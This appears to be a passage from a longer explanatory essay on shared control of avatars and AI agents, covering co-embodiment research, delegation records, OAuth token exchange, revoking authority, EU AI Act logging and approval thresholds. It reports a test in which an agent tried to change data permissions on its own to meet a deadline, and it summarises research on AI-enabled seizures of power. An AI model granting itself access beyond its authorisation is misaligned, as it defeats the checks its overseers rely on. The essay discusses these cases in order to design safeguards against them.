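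The holders have now approved a different experiment, MannyBotto's *BIP-96*. Each week, Botto picks its own favourite from the 20 images with the most support and publishes its reasons, while the winner of the vote still goes to auction. If the two choices usually match, Botto has probably learned from the votes what its voters choose. If they don't, the holders will have to decide, presumably by a vote weighted by tokens, whether to trust Botto's judgement over their own.

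## What happens when several people steer one avatar or robot at once?

When two people steer one robot arm, the arm needs a new position many times a second, so the software has to combine their inputs into one movement without further input from either person. That leaves a fraction of a second to resolve a conflict, whereas Botto's voters have a week to choose a picture, and Ben and Chloe had an evening to settle their dispute over the release.

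People who share control of an arm learn little about each other by watching it. *ShareYourReality* (Venkatraj, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) points out that each person sees only the combined movement, which includes their own. Most of the research uses avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual reality (VR). Researchers call it virtual co-embodiment when two people move one avatar and both see through its eyes.

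### Ways to merge two inputs

The simplest method is to average. If Ana holds her hand 20 centimetres above a table and Ben holds his at 60, the avatar's hand goes to 40. A weighted blend does the same with unequal shares of control:

x = w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are the two people's hand positions and *w* is the first person's share of control, from 0 to 1. If Ana has a quarter of the control and her hand is at 20 centimetres while the other person's is at 60, the avatar's hand goes to 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50 centimetres. Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, built a system that blends the position and angle of the hands this way at 90 frames a second. Each person keeps their own view, because a picture that moves independently of the viewer's head can cause motion sickness.

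Blending fails badly when there are two good options with a bad one between them. Suppose Ana and Ben are steering a small wheeled robot towards a board that is one metre wide and two metres ahead. Ana aims 30 degrees to the left of it and Ben aims 30 degrees to the right. With equal shares, the robot's heading is

0.5 × (−30°) + 0.5 × 30° = 0°,

and it drives into the middle of the board. Either of them alone would have missed it.

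Adding up their ratings, as in the previous section, would have prevented this. If each person rates their own side 10, the other side 8 and a crash 0, left and right each total 18 and the crash totals 0. A blend averages the movements instead of the ratings, so it picks the one option that both people rate 0.

Dividing control unequally helps only if one person has much more of it than the other. To miss the board, the robot has to head about 14 degrees to one side, so one person needs at least 74% of the control, and more once we allow for the robot's width. Steering harder doesn't help, because if Ana and Ben both see the board coming and each turn another 20 degrees their own way, the average is still zero.

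With three operators, the software could use the middle heading instead of the average. If two people aim 30 and 25 degrees left and the third aims 30 degrees right, the average is about 8 degrees left, which sends the robot into the board. The middle heading, 25 degrees left, misses it. Two operators have no middle heading, so a designer could make the robot stop when their commands differ widely, or let obstacle-avoiding software pick a side. If the software picks, it settles the disagreement, and the robot has become a shared agent in the sense used for chat channels.

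Another approach is to give each person different body parts, such as one arm each. Designers can also divide a single arm by function. Idei, Akasaka and colleagues (2022), in *A Preliminary Study on Legal Issues Associated with Cybernetic Avatar Society*, mention a robot arm whose operators control different movements, such as rotating it and choosing which way it bends. If Ana controlled the robot's direction and Ben its speed, the robot would pass the board on the left. But the parts often depend on each other. In a good throw, the fingers let go at the right point in the arm's swing, which two people may find hard to time.

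Finally, control can switch between people, so that only one steers at a time. Fribourg and colleagues suggest that a person might take over by moving more than a set amount. Switching also avoids the board, but if Ben takes over from Ana while his hand is 40 centimetres higher than hers, the robot's arm will jump. The software can prevent this by shifting control gradually from Ana to Ben over a second or so, but their movements are blended again during that time.

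### Crowds at the controls

Ken Goldberg and his colleagues tried turn-taking before they built the Ouija arm. Their Telegarden, which went online in 1995, let web visitors plant and water a small garden with a robot arm, one request at a time. The Ouija arm instead combined everybody's mouse movements. Averaging works well when everyone is aiming at the same spot. If people's errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so 25 people together miss by about a fifth as much as one person does. The arm showed that strangers could move one machine together without training, but a Ouija board is an easy test because it has no obstacles and no wrong answers.

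The group's later Tele-Actor replaced the arm with a person wearing a camera. Web visitors voted on what this person should do next by marking places in the picture. Because they were choosing between distinct options, the person didn't get sent to an empty spot halfway between two popular ones. Voting is too slow for steering a moving arm, but the Tele-Actor could wait for the result.

Twitch Plays Pokémon used both direct input and voting with a far larger crowd. In February 2014 an anonymous programmer connected the video game *Pokémon Red* to the chat of a channel on Twitch, a live video site. Viewers typed the names of buttons, and the software pressed them one after another, so each command had full control for an instant before control switched to the next. Viewers saw the results late, so many commands were meant for a situation that had already passed. The character often wandered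 back and forth or undid its own progress.

When the crowd got stuck in a maze, the programmer added a mode called democracy, in which the software collected commands for some seconds and carried out only the most popular one. Some viewers hated it and protested by making the character repeatedly open and close its menu. The programmer then let viewers vote on whether to use democracy or direct input, which was called anarchy. The crowd finished the game on 1 March, after about 16 days. More than a million people had taken part.

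Voting suited the maze because one wrong step there could undo many right ones. Elsewhere direct input was good enough, and many viewers found it more fun. The episode doesn't show which mode works better in general, since the crowd chose the mode and tended to want voting in the hardest places. The game's character also stood still when nobody pressed anything, whereas a robot carrying a load may not be able to stop safely while its operators vote.

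### How much control people feel

Fribourg and colleagues tested 24 men in 12 pairs of strangers. Both men in a pair sat at a table, saw the same virtual right arm as their own and reached out to touch one of four spheres. They weren't allowed to talk. The software gave one man 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the control and his partner the rest. After each reach, which took about three seconds, both rated how much they had felt in control, from 1 to 7. Each man did this 135 times.

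There were three tasks. In the free task, each man chose a sphere for himself, so the two could be aiming at different ones. In the target task, the software highlighted the sphere to touch. In the trajectory task, it also drew a path that they had to follow. I calculated the ratings in the table from the straight lines that Fribourg and colleagues fitted to their data. The last row shows what the ratings would be if feelings matched real control exactly and people used the scale evenly.

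| Share of control | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free task | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Target task | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Trajectory task | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Exact match | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

People noticed how much control they had, because their ratings rose steadily with it in every task. But when both men knew which sphere to touch, a man with no control still rated his control in the target task at nearly 3. He had reached for the sphere and the arm had gone there, so he felt partly in control. One participant wondered after a good reach whether he had really moved the arm himself. The feeling of control thus depends partly on whether the arm does what a person wanted, even if someone else moved it.

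The free task is the closest of these to Ana and Ben's board, because the two men could want different things. Pairs finished it faster when one man had all the control than when they shared it, and a few said they felt they were competing. When the software highlighted the sphere, the way control was divided made no significant difference to how long the task took.

Venkatraj and colleagues tested 20 pairs with control split 25–75, 50–50 and 75–25. To help partners sense each other, both people's controllers vibrated in half of the trials whenever their hands overlapped in the virtual space. When people could choose their own target, they felt less in control with the vibration than without it, possibly because it reminded them that somebody else was also moving the hand. If so, a signal that makes people's sense of control more accurate may also make the shared body less pleasant to use.

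### Moving and learning together

Two people can also move one avatar's arm together better than either moves their own avatar's arm. In *Individuals Prioritize the Reach Straightness and Hand Jerk of a Shared Avatar* (Hagiwara, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020), pairs reached for virtual cubes, sometimes with an avatar each and sometimes with one avatar whose arm followed the average of their movements. Both partners always had the same target. The paper's statistics correspond to 20 people in ten pairs.

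The shared hand moved straighter and more smoothly than people's own hands did, whether they reached alone or together. It also started moving sooner than a person alone, although it took just as long to touch the cube. People rated their control of the shared arm at more than the true 50%. They rated their control at less than 100% when they had the avatar to themselves, so they weren't just giving high numbers.

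Averaging the two partners' movements explains some of this improvement. If Ana's hand drifts left and Ben's drifts right, the average goes straight, which helps with reaching a cube but makes it harder to avoid a board. The average also starts to move as soon as the quicker partner does. But averaging can't explain all of the improvement, because each person's own hand also moved straighter and more smoothly in the shared condition than it did alone. Their hands also moved further apart and missed the cube by more, though the avatar's hand was about as accurate as a person working alone. Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that people were steering the avatar's hand and letting their own hands move however that required.

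A teacher and a learner can share an avatar for the same reason. *Effects of Collaborative Training Using Virtual Co-embodiment on Motor Skill Learning* (Kodama, Mizuho and colleagues, 2023) compared this with the usual VR method, in which the learner follows a see-through image of the teacher's body. Venkatraj and colleagues report that learning was more efficient in the shared avatar, and that how control was split made no significant difference. *Virtual Co-embodiment* (2023), a summary by the Kuzuoka Narumi Lab at the University of Tokyo, adds that sharing an avatar beat practising alone while watching a demonstration.

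But the learner eventually has to manage without the teacher, who contributed to the good shared movements. *Addressing Performance Drop in Motor Learning in Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Inoue, Hashiura and colleagues, 2025) proposes making people more aware of how their movements differ. This fits the ratings above, since a learner who feels responsible for the teacher's good movements has little reason to correct their own.

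### Japan's plans for cybernetic avatars

Japan's government has made shared avatars part of its Moonshot research programme. The programme's first goal is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050, largely through cybernetic avatars. The term covers robots and on-screen figures that act in a person's place, as well as technology that extends a person's own abilities. *Cybernetic Avatars*, a set of slides by Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, lists the targets. By 2030, one person should be able to use more than ten avatars for a single task. By 2050, many people should be able to operate large numbers of avatars and robots together on large and complex tasks.

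The law does not yet specifically address these plans. Shimpo explains that an avatar is legally a thing, like a machine or a piece of software, and so can't act as anyone's representative. *Cybernetic Avatars and Society* (Nakano, Kanda and colleagues, 2025), a book chapter that Shimpo co-wrote, states that no regulations deal with developing or using cybernetic avatars. This must mean rules written specially for them, because general law still applies when an avatar hurts somebody.

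Idei and colleagues consider a case in which several people are operating one avatar on a building site when its arm, which is holding equipment, hits a passer-by. Article 719 of Japan's Civil Code makes people who jointly cause harm by a wrongful act liable together for all of it. In 1972 a court in Yokkaichi held that people's acts count as joint if society would regard them as a single whole, and that an act can count even if it would have caused no harm by itself. Idei and colleagues conclude that operators working towards one purpose would probably be liable together. They add that each operator's contribution is limited, so the company that connects the operators to the machine may sometimes be liable too. Their report is an interpretation of existing law, has not been peer reviewed and cites no ruling about an avatar.

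Anyone who wants compensation also has to find out who was operating the avatar, and Idei and colleagues say that Japan has no established system for this. They propose that avatar companies check their users' identities and that special platforms admit only verified users. Avatars with several operators would keep logs to help establish who caused what, and special insurance would cover accidents. Idei and colleagues would let industry write most of the detailed rules, while the state would set the framework and check that the rules work.

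Shimpo proposes authenticating the operator, certifying the avatar and guaranteeing the link between the two, a step he calls notarisation. He wants the system to check the operator continuously, so that it would detect someone else taking over halfway through, and he hopes to have the technology by 2030. A certification authority would distinguish authorised avatars from those of unknown origin. People could still use an avatar anonymously in public as long as its manager could identify them.

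These checks would show who was connected when the arm hit the passer-by, but not whose movement caused it. To show that, the logs would have to record each person's input and share of control from moment to moment. Such logs are also detailed records of people at work. Nakano and colleagues' voluntary draft guidelines for developers recommend getting an operator's consent before using the logs. They also recommend telling people when AI, rather than a person, is running an avatar.

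More guidance may follow. The programme's group on ethics and law held a meeting on multiple bodies and legal liability in 2022 and planned guidelines for avatar users and their employers, according to *Designing the ethics and institutions for a CA society* (Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2023). Shineha (2025), in *Exploring the ethical, legal, and social implications of cybernetic avatars*, reviewed work on related technologies and still found accountability and gaps in regulation among the recurring problems.

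### Feeling responsible

The crash into the board closely fits the principle in the Yokkaichi ruling, because neither Ana's heading nor Ben's would have caused it alone. Yet both could truthfully say they had steered away from the board. Whoever chose equal averaging is at least as responsible as Ana and Ben, because that person could have foreseen the crash before anyone touched the controls.

Operators' own accounts of an accident may not be reliable. In *It's My Fingers' Fault*, Li, Hatada and Narumi (2025) had 24 participants throw a virtual ball while a partner controlled the fingers of their right hand. The participants then divided up financial gains and losses. Li and colleagues asked them how much control they had felt and also measured this indirectly through intentional binding, which is people's tendency to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel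 they caused the effect.

By this measure, participants felt more strongly that they had caused the throws that failed, but they were reluctant to accept responsibility for them or pay the penalties. They may have been protecting their money, or they may have reasoned, reasonably enough, that a throw can fail because someone else released the ball at the wrong moment. People's willingness to take responsibility was also linked to how much they generally believe they control events in their lives.

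People felt less control in a shared task when Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) led them to believe that an artificial partner might act. Reported control and intentional binding can also differ when there is no partner. In Mariano et al. (2026), each participant had their own avatar. Participants reported more control when they moved actively than when they were moved passively, whether or not the avatar copied them, but intentional binding appeared only when the avatar copied them.

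An operator who feels in control of movements they did not make might sincerely accept blame for a partner's mistake, and a trainee with the same feeling might ask to work alone too soon. People who feel no control over movements they are causing may not let go of the controls when they should. These feelings don't change what each person contributed, but they can affect how much we blame someone, because a person who could not notice that their input was doing harm had less chance to stop. An operator's account is therefore some evidence of what they knew, but poor evidence of who moved the arm. Displaying each person's current share of control would help with both problems, although, like the vibration, it might make the shared body feel less like one's own.

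The laboratory findings cover a narrow range of conditions so far. Podkosova and Brument (2024), in *Towards Full Body Co-Embodiment of Human and Non-Human Avatars in Virtual Reality*, note that most studies have seated their participants and shared only the upper body. Kubota, Yonezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Co-embodiment Experience*, add that the usual task is reaching for a fixed object, and have built a system with moving targets and lines to trace. Fribourg and colleagues changed each person's share of control on every trial, so participants could not get used to one. They also wired the two computers together to keep delays short, whereas people operating a robot from different cities would each see it respond late. Nobody in these experiments could injure a passer-by, and that risk might make operators more careful, or quicker to blame the other person.

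## How is it recorded who told the agent to do what?

After an accident with a shared robot arm, investigators need to know whose movement caused it. After a bad release at Ben and Chloe's company, they need to know whose decision it was, and an ordinary log may not help. Such logs identify the account that acted. If the agent releases Ben's fix through its own account, the entry might read

Wednesday 21:10, release-agent, released version 318.

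This is accurate, but it leaves out Ben, who asked for the release, Chloe, who objected, and whoever approved it. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an agent that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the agent tried to change the permissions itself. With an administrator's account it could have succeeded, and the log would have shown what looked like a routine change by an administrator.

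An agent that uses Ben's login causes the opposite problem. Logs often don't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), the OpenID Foundation paper behind Kolhe's example of the finance chief. The log would then show Ben releasing the fix, even if the agent had misunderstood him.

### What the record should hold

A delegation record is a stored, checkable statement of who authorised the agent to do what, within which limits and until when. A sample record in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists a support worker's role, three permitted actions, the customer and region they apply to, an expiry time and the version of the policy the permissions are based on. The version number is useful because the policy may have changed by the time anyone reads the record.

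Vuppala prefers a record that covers a single task. It names the agent, the employee's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, and it expires if nobody uses it. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a proposal from the security company Helixar, adds a plain-language statement of what the person authorised and a digital signature that reveals later changes.

None of these examples has a field for an objection. A shared agent's record needs one, together with the rule that decided the matter, because otherwise a disputed order looks like an undisputed one. Suppose Ben and Chloe's company has a release policy that puts faults that lose data ahead of demonstrations, and Ana has the authority to apply it. The record for Wednesday could look like this:

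| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Ben, Wednesday 16:00: release the fix tonight |
| Instruction overridden | Chloe, Wednesday 17:00: change nothing before Thursday's demonstration |
| Rule that overrode it | Release policy, version 12: repairs to faults that lose data come before demonstrations |
| Approver | Ana, Wednesday 20:40, confirmed with her passkey; the screen showed both messages |
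| Scope | Release version 318 to customers once; restore version 317 if necessary |
| Limits | Only if version 318 passes every test |
| Expiry | Thursday 08:00 |

On Friday, Chloe can see from the record that the agent received her order and which rule overrode it. She can then argue that the fault wasn't causing data loss, or that the rule is bad. The record can't show whether Ana was right, or whether she read the messages before she confirmed.

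The record's reliability depends on how people and software fill it in. Vuppala says a confirmation means nothing if the agent can press its own approve button, so he wants risky approvals to require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check. The names should come from the login system, because a language model could attribute an order to the wrong person. He also wants refused attempts recorded in a log that the agent can't edit, which would have preserved the evidence from his test.

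### Token exchange

The release system has to decide within moments whether to carry out the agent's request. Companies usually handle this with tokens, which are short signed passes that one program shows to another. OAuth, the most common standard for issuing them, lets people give a program access to an account without handing over their password. An extension from 2020, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets an agent swap a token about Ben for one that names both of them. In Ben's case it could work as follows:

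1. Ben logs in, and the agent receives a token that represents him. The agent also has a token of its own.
2. The agent sends both to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens. Ben's token goes in a required field, `subject_token`, and the agent's goes in an optional one, `actor_token`. The agent also states which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
3. The server checks the tokens and the company's policy. Ben's token may include a field, `may_act`, that names the agent as someone allowed to act for him.
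4. The server issues a new token. Its `sub` field names Ben, its `act` field names the agent, and other fields give the permitted actions and the expiry time.
5. The agent shows the new token to the release system, which checks it before doing anything.

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity while it acts for Ben. The server can instead issue a token that names only Ben, which they call impersonation. The release system then can't tell the agent from him. The standard allows both, so a company that wants both names in its logs has to configure the server for delegation. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the most common mistake in doing so is to have the server check whether Ben's token is addressed to the system the agent wants to reach, when at that stage it is addressed to the agent.

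If the agent passes work to another program, the server can preserve the history by nesting one `act` field inside another. Under the standard, the receiving system must ignore the earlier actors when it decides on access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that recording a chain doesn't reduce the permissions of anyone in it. A token that allows an agent to read documents and send email also doesn't stop it from emailing confidential documents to an outsider. The user's name can also get lost, as in a case from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) where a coordinating agent gives a helper part of a task, and the helper calls a tool with a token that identifies the software but not the user.

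Even a correct token holds much less than the record above. It can show that the agent acted for Ben, what it was allowed to do and when that permission ends, but its standard fields don't include Ana's approval, Chloe's order or the rule. The company can link the token to the record by giving the record a number and putting that number in the token.

### Two people in one field

Suppose the policy requires both Ben and Chloe to approve any release on the night before a demonstration, and they do. The token's `sub` field can name only one of them. Putting Chloe in the `act` field would show her acting as Ben's representative, and if she were in a nested `act` field, the release system would have to ignore her. A shared account such as "release-team" would fit in `sub` but hide who had agreed.

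Engineers at the IETF have tried to represent several people in one token. In *Multi-Subject JSON Web Token (JWT)* (2022), Shekh-Yusef proposed putting one person's token inside another's. Slides for a meeting that July, *Nested JWT* (Shekh-Yusef, Hardt and De Marco, 2022), include the case of two or more people of equal standing, such as a married couple, and list an audit trail among the purposes. That would suit Ben and Chloe well. But the draft, later renamed *JSON Web Token (JWT) Embedded Tokens*, was last revised in December 2023 and has expired.

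Dalugoda proposes using two tokens. Ben's approval produces one, and Chloe's produces another that refers to his. Whoever checks them verifies each token, the link between them and the session they share. This keeps the two approvals separate and works without contacting a central server. However, the same link also marks a token that replaces an old one, so software that finds Chloe's token linked to Ben's needs some other way to tell whether she joined his decision or overruled it.

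The two approvals may also differ. If Ben allows a release between 18:00 and midnight and Chloe allows one between 21:00 and 08:00, the agent has joint approval only for the overlap:

[18:00, 24:00] ∩ [21:00, 08:00 next day] = [21:00, 24:00]

Dalugoda's checks for joint approval don't include this comparison, so the company's own software would have to make it.

Another approach is to count approvals before issuing any token. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines a group delegation as one that is valid only if several principals authorise it, for example two out of three. The authorization server could check the record for both approvals and then issue an ordinary token in the agent's name with the record's number attached. This is probably the best choice inside one company, because the release system needs only a small change and the names stay in one place. It works less well between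 companies, because the second company would have to trust the first company's server.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a related design, in which software checks an agent's authority against the same versioned company record that governs human delegates. The software also reserves part of any overall limit before it lets the agent act. If Ana's team has $5,000 to spend, two requests for $3,000 can't both go through just because each is below the limit.

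None of these methods provides a way to record an objection in the token. Tokens exist to prove permission, and Chloe's order to change nothing doesn't grant any.

### Standards work

Early proposals already assumed that each agent had one person behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for "a specific human user", and that it has permission for what it does. The OpenID Foundation's paper, published nine months later, acknowledges the gap: "No popular protocol exists to support shared agents." It finds that existing standards work well when an agent serves one user inside one company while that user is present, but may fall short when the agent has to apply several people's permissions at once.

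People submitted many drafts on agents to the IETF in 2026. These drafts are their authors' proposals, not standards, and they lapse after about six months unless renewed. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to use the `act` field across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Two drafts from July mostly combine existing work. *AI-Auth* (2026) applies current standards to agents and looks for gaps, and the *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) links evidence of a user's consent to chains of delegation.

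The August draft *Authorization use cases* (2026) comes closest to what Chloe needs, because it calls for evidence of what an agent did and who directly approved it, not just of what it was allowed to do. But most of this work concerns longer chains of agents and programs, and very little concerns several people at the start of the chain. A September review, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, still lists conflicts among several principals as a subject for future work.

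The US standards agency NIST has proposed design principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update, the principles would separate the component that decides what an agent attempts from the one that decides what the agent is allowed to do. This fits David C's advice to enforce limits with ordinary software outside the model.

### Owners and sponsors

Each task may have its own requester and approver, but someone also has to be responsible for the agent itself. *AI Identity* (2026) cites an industry group that argues companies need a registry of agents and an owner of record for every agent's identity.

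Microsoft's documentation for Entra Agent ID, its service for managing agents' accounts, distinguishes owners, who handle an agent's technical settings, from sponsors, who are responsible for its business purpose and decide whether the company still needs it. Chloe could therefore sponsor the release agent without being able to change how it works. If a sponsor leaves, the role passes to the sponsor's manager, so the agent still has a sponsor on record, although the manager may never have used it.

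Until recently, only an agent's creator could manage it in Copilot's Agent Builder, Microsoft's tool for making simple agents. If that person left, it could become unclear who was responsible for the agent. Asböck (2026) reports in *Copilot Agent Builder supports multiple agent owners and a redesigned sharing experience* that an agent can now have several owners with identical rights. Microsoft calls them owners, but their permission is named "Editor". Owners must be individuals, not groups.

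If Ana and Ben both own an agent, it still has an owner when one of them leaves. But Ben can also rewrite Ana's instructions, and a list of owners shows only who could have changed them. A company also needs a dated history of the instructions, because a standing instruction can decide a dispute weeks after someone wrote it.

When a company retires an agent, it needs to do more than cancel the agent's current tokens, since an intruder can get in through a forgotten account. South recommends also deleting the agent's identity, removing it from every list of permitted users and transferring whatever it owns.

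### When Ben loses his authority

Suppose the agent starts Wednesday's release at 21:10. The product runs on ten servers, and the agent updates them one at a time. It has finished four when the company moves Ben to another department and withdraws his authority over releases.

Whether the agent should stop depends on why it was allowed to start. Ana approved the release and Ben only asked for it, so the approval still stands. Vuppala would pause a task for review if the requester is no longer eligible, but in his example the requester would also gain access to the data. It makes less sense to pause a repair because the engineer who suggested it has changed jobs.

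The answer is different if the agent relied on Ben's approval. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, studied agents that receive authority from several other agents. They represent this as a network *G*, in which each link *e* passes authority from one agent to the next, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point. If someone withdraws link *e*, the agents that lose their authority are

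reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

which means those that were connected before and no longer are. An agent with another route keeps its authority. Older methods that cancel everything below a withdrawn link would wrongly stop that agent as well.

The same reasoning applies to people. If either Ana's or Ben's approval is enough, the agent carries on with Ana's. If the company requires both, the agent loses its authority immediately. If it requires two of three, the agent may continue only if Chloe also approved. The formula covers only the case where any one approval is enough, and Liu and colleagues say that other rules need their own formulas.

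They also point out a problem with withdrawing two people's authority at once. Suppose either Ana's or Ben's approval is enough to keep the agent running, and the company withdraws both in the same minute. If the software considers each withdrawal separately, it finds both times that the other person's approval remains, and it leaves the agent running with nobody's approval. The software has to remove both approvals before it checks whether any remain.

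The agent's token may still work after the company has decided that the agent must stop. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another creates no close link between them, so cancelling Ben's token doesn't automatically cancel the agent's. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute, which would limit the damage. If it lasted an hour, the agent could finish all ten servers. South suggests also limiting the number of operations, because agents work so fast. If each token covered only one server, the agent would need a new token for the next server, and the authorization server could refuse to issue it.

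*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that withdrawing authority during a task must interrupt a long chain of agents, and that checking permissions at the beginning isn't enough. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the effect of an interruption depends on how far the work has got. If Ben's authority is withdrawn after the agent has updated four servers, the withdrawal doesn't reverse those updates. If the agent has already sent the order for the fifth, only the release system can cancel it, and if no reply has arrived, someone must find out whether the update took place. The agent can leave the last five servers alone.

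Stopping halfway through a release could also be the worst result, since some customers would have the old version and some the new. The record should state in advance whether the agent finishes the release or restores the old version if an approval lapses. The permission to restore has to last longer than the permission to release, or the agent will be unable to undo a partial release.

The agent's memory is harder to deal with. Over several months it may have stored Ben's order to skip a slow test, his report that the fault loses data, and a file it read using his login. According to Zhou and Zhang, revoking access can block future reading, but what an agent has already stored needs separate controls. The company could cancel Ben's standing orders, keep his factual reports and delete what the agent knew only through his access. This requires the software to label each memory with its source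 when the agent stores it. If the agent has combined the file with other material in a summary, deleting only Ben's part may be impossible. A withdrawal also can't undo anything the agent has already posted in the channel.

### Log duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep logs. These systems include AI for hiring, judging people's creditworthiness and assigning work according to employees' behaviour. Article 12 requires the systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers (under Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (under Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

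An agent that only releases software probably isn't high-risk. It might become high-risk if Ana also had it assign work to her engineers based on their past performance.

The Act doesn't generally require a log to show who gave an order or whose order was overruled. It comes closest with systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Article 14 normally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who confirmed it.

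Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Records as surveillance

A complete set of delegation records would also show how late Ben works, how often Chloe loses a dispute and who tends to disagree with Ana. A manager could bring this up in a pay review. Staff who expect that may settle their disputes by phone and have one person type the agreed order, and the record would then contain less than an ordinary chat does. South acknowledges that the traces that make an audit possible can also be used to build a detailed profile of someone's behaviour. Dalugoda accepts that delegation tokens may be personal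 data under EU privacy law.

One way to protect people's privacy is to record less about them. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the necessary data in a token, and sometimes only a pseudonym. But in a team of three, everyone can guess who is behind the pseudonym that keeps asking for releases. Dalugoda's design allows a company to remove the person's details before passing a token on, but then nobody can verify the signature. South mentions cryptographic methods that could prove that an authorised person approved something without revealing who it was. Such proof might satisfy a customer, but not Chloe, who wants to know who overruled her.

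A more promising approach is to limit the records. A company could keep full records only for actions that are disputed or hard to reverse, restrict them to the people involved unless someone contests a decision, and delete them after a fixed period. It could also forbid their use in pay reviews. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that people who let an agent use their accounts should be able to see what it did and under what authorisation. The record also protects Ben and Chloe if they, like Ana, can read it. Without it, Ben may take the blame for a release that Ana approved, because only his name is in the log.

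These limits depend on the employer keeping to them, and staff can't easily avoid being recorded if the agent is the only way to release software. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their consent.

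## Does sharing control make an agent safer or leave nobody responsible?

Ana is the only person recorded as approving Wednesday's release. The company might feel safer if Chloe or another engineer had to approve too, since a bad release would then have to get past more people. But people may check less carefully when they know someone else is also checking, and if the release fails, each can blame the others.

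### What extra approvals gain and cost

Suppose three people can approve an agent's requests, and each wrongly approves 10% of the bad ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that a bad request gets through is then

- 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% if any one of them may approve it
- 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% if two must approve it
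- 0.1³ = 0.1% if all three must approve it.

Letting any one of the three approve a request is worse than having a single approver, who would pass only 10% of bad requests. Ben can ask one person after another until somebody says yes, which is easy in a busy channel.

Extra approvals also cause delays. If each of three people is available 90% of the time, at least two are available 97.2% of the time, but all three only 72.9%.

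| Approvals needed | Bad requests that get through | Time when enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three approvals seems like a good compromise. Requiring the third stops another 27 of every 1,000 bad requests but delays another 243 of every 1,000 requests overall. If only 10 requests in 1,000 are bad, that is 900 extra delays for each extra bad request stopped. This might be justified for an agent that can delete a customer database, but not for one that corrects spelling in menus. People also refuse good requests by mistake. If each approver does so 10% of the time, requiring all three approvals blocks 27.1% of good requests.

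The company also has to decide what happens when too few approvers answer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests denying the action by default. That makes sense for a payment that can wait until morning, but less sense for an urgent repair like Ben's.

### Where one person should not be enough

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act normally requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a remote identification separately before anyone acts on it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of remote identification systems, so the exception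 could cover many of the cases that matter most.

The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The word "separately" suggests that each must examine the match personally. But the article doesn't forbid one from seeing the other's answer first, and both start from the match the machine proposed.

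Two-person confirmation of a face match is mainly a safeguard against honest mistakes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, are more concerned with deliberate abuse. They point out that even dictators today need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. An AI system that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks could make many of them unnecessary. Someone who could direct such a system alone might then seize power without anyone's cooperation. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to try, and that a seizure of power could happen even in an established democracy. They argue that nobody should be able to direct very capable systems alone.

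If other people have to approve a dangerous order, they can refuse it, much as soldiers can today. This is a strong argument for requiring shared approval in systems with that much power, though it doesn't apply to an agent that releases software. The protection also depends heavily on who the approvers are. If three people must approve an order, a president who can dismiss the other two is unlikely to be stopped by them, and three conspirators can approve it together. The approvers would have to come from bodies with different interests, and the president must not be able to switch off the requirement alone.

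### Approvers who follow one another

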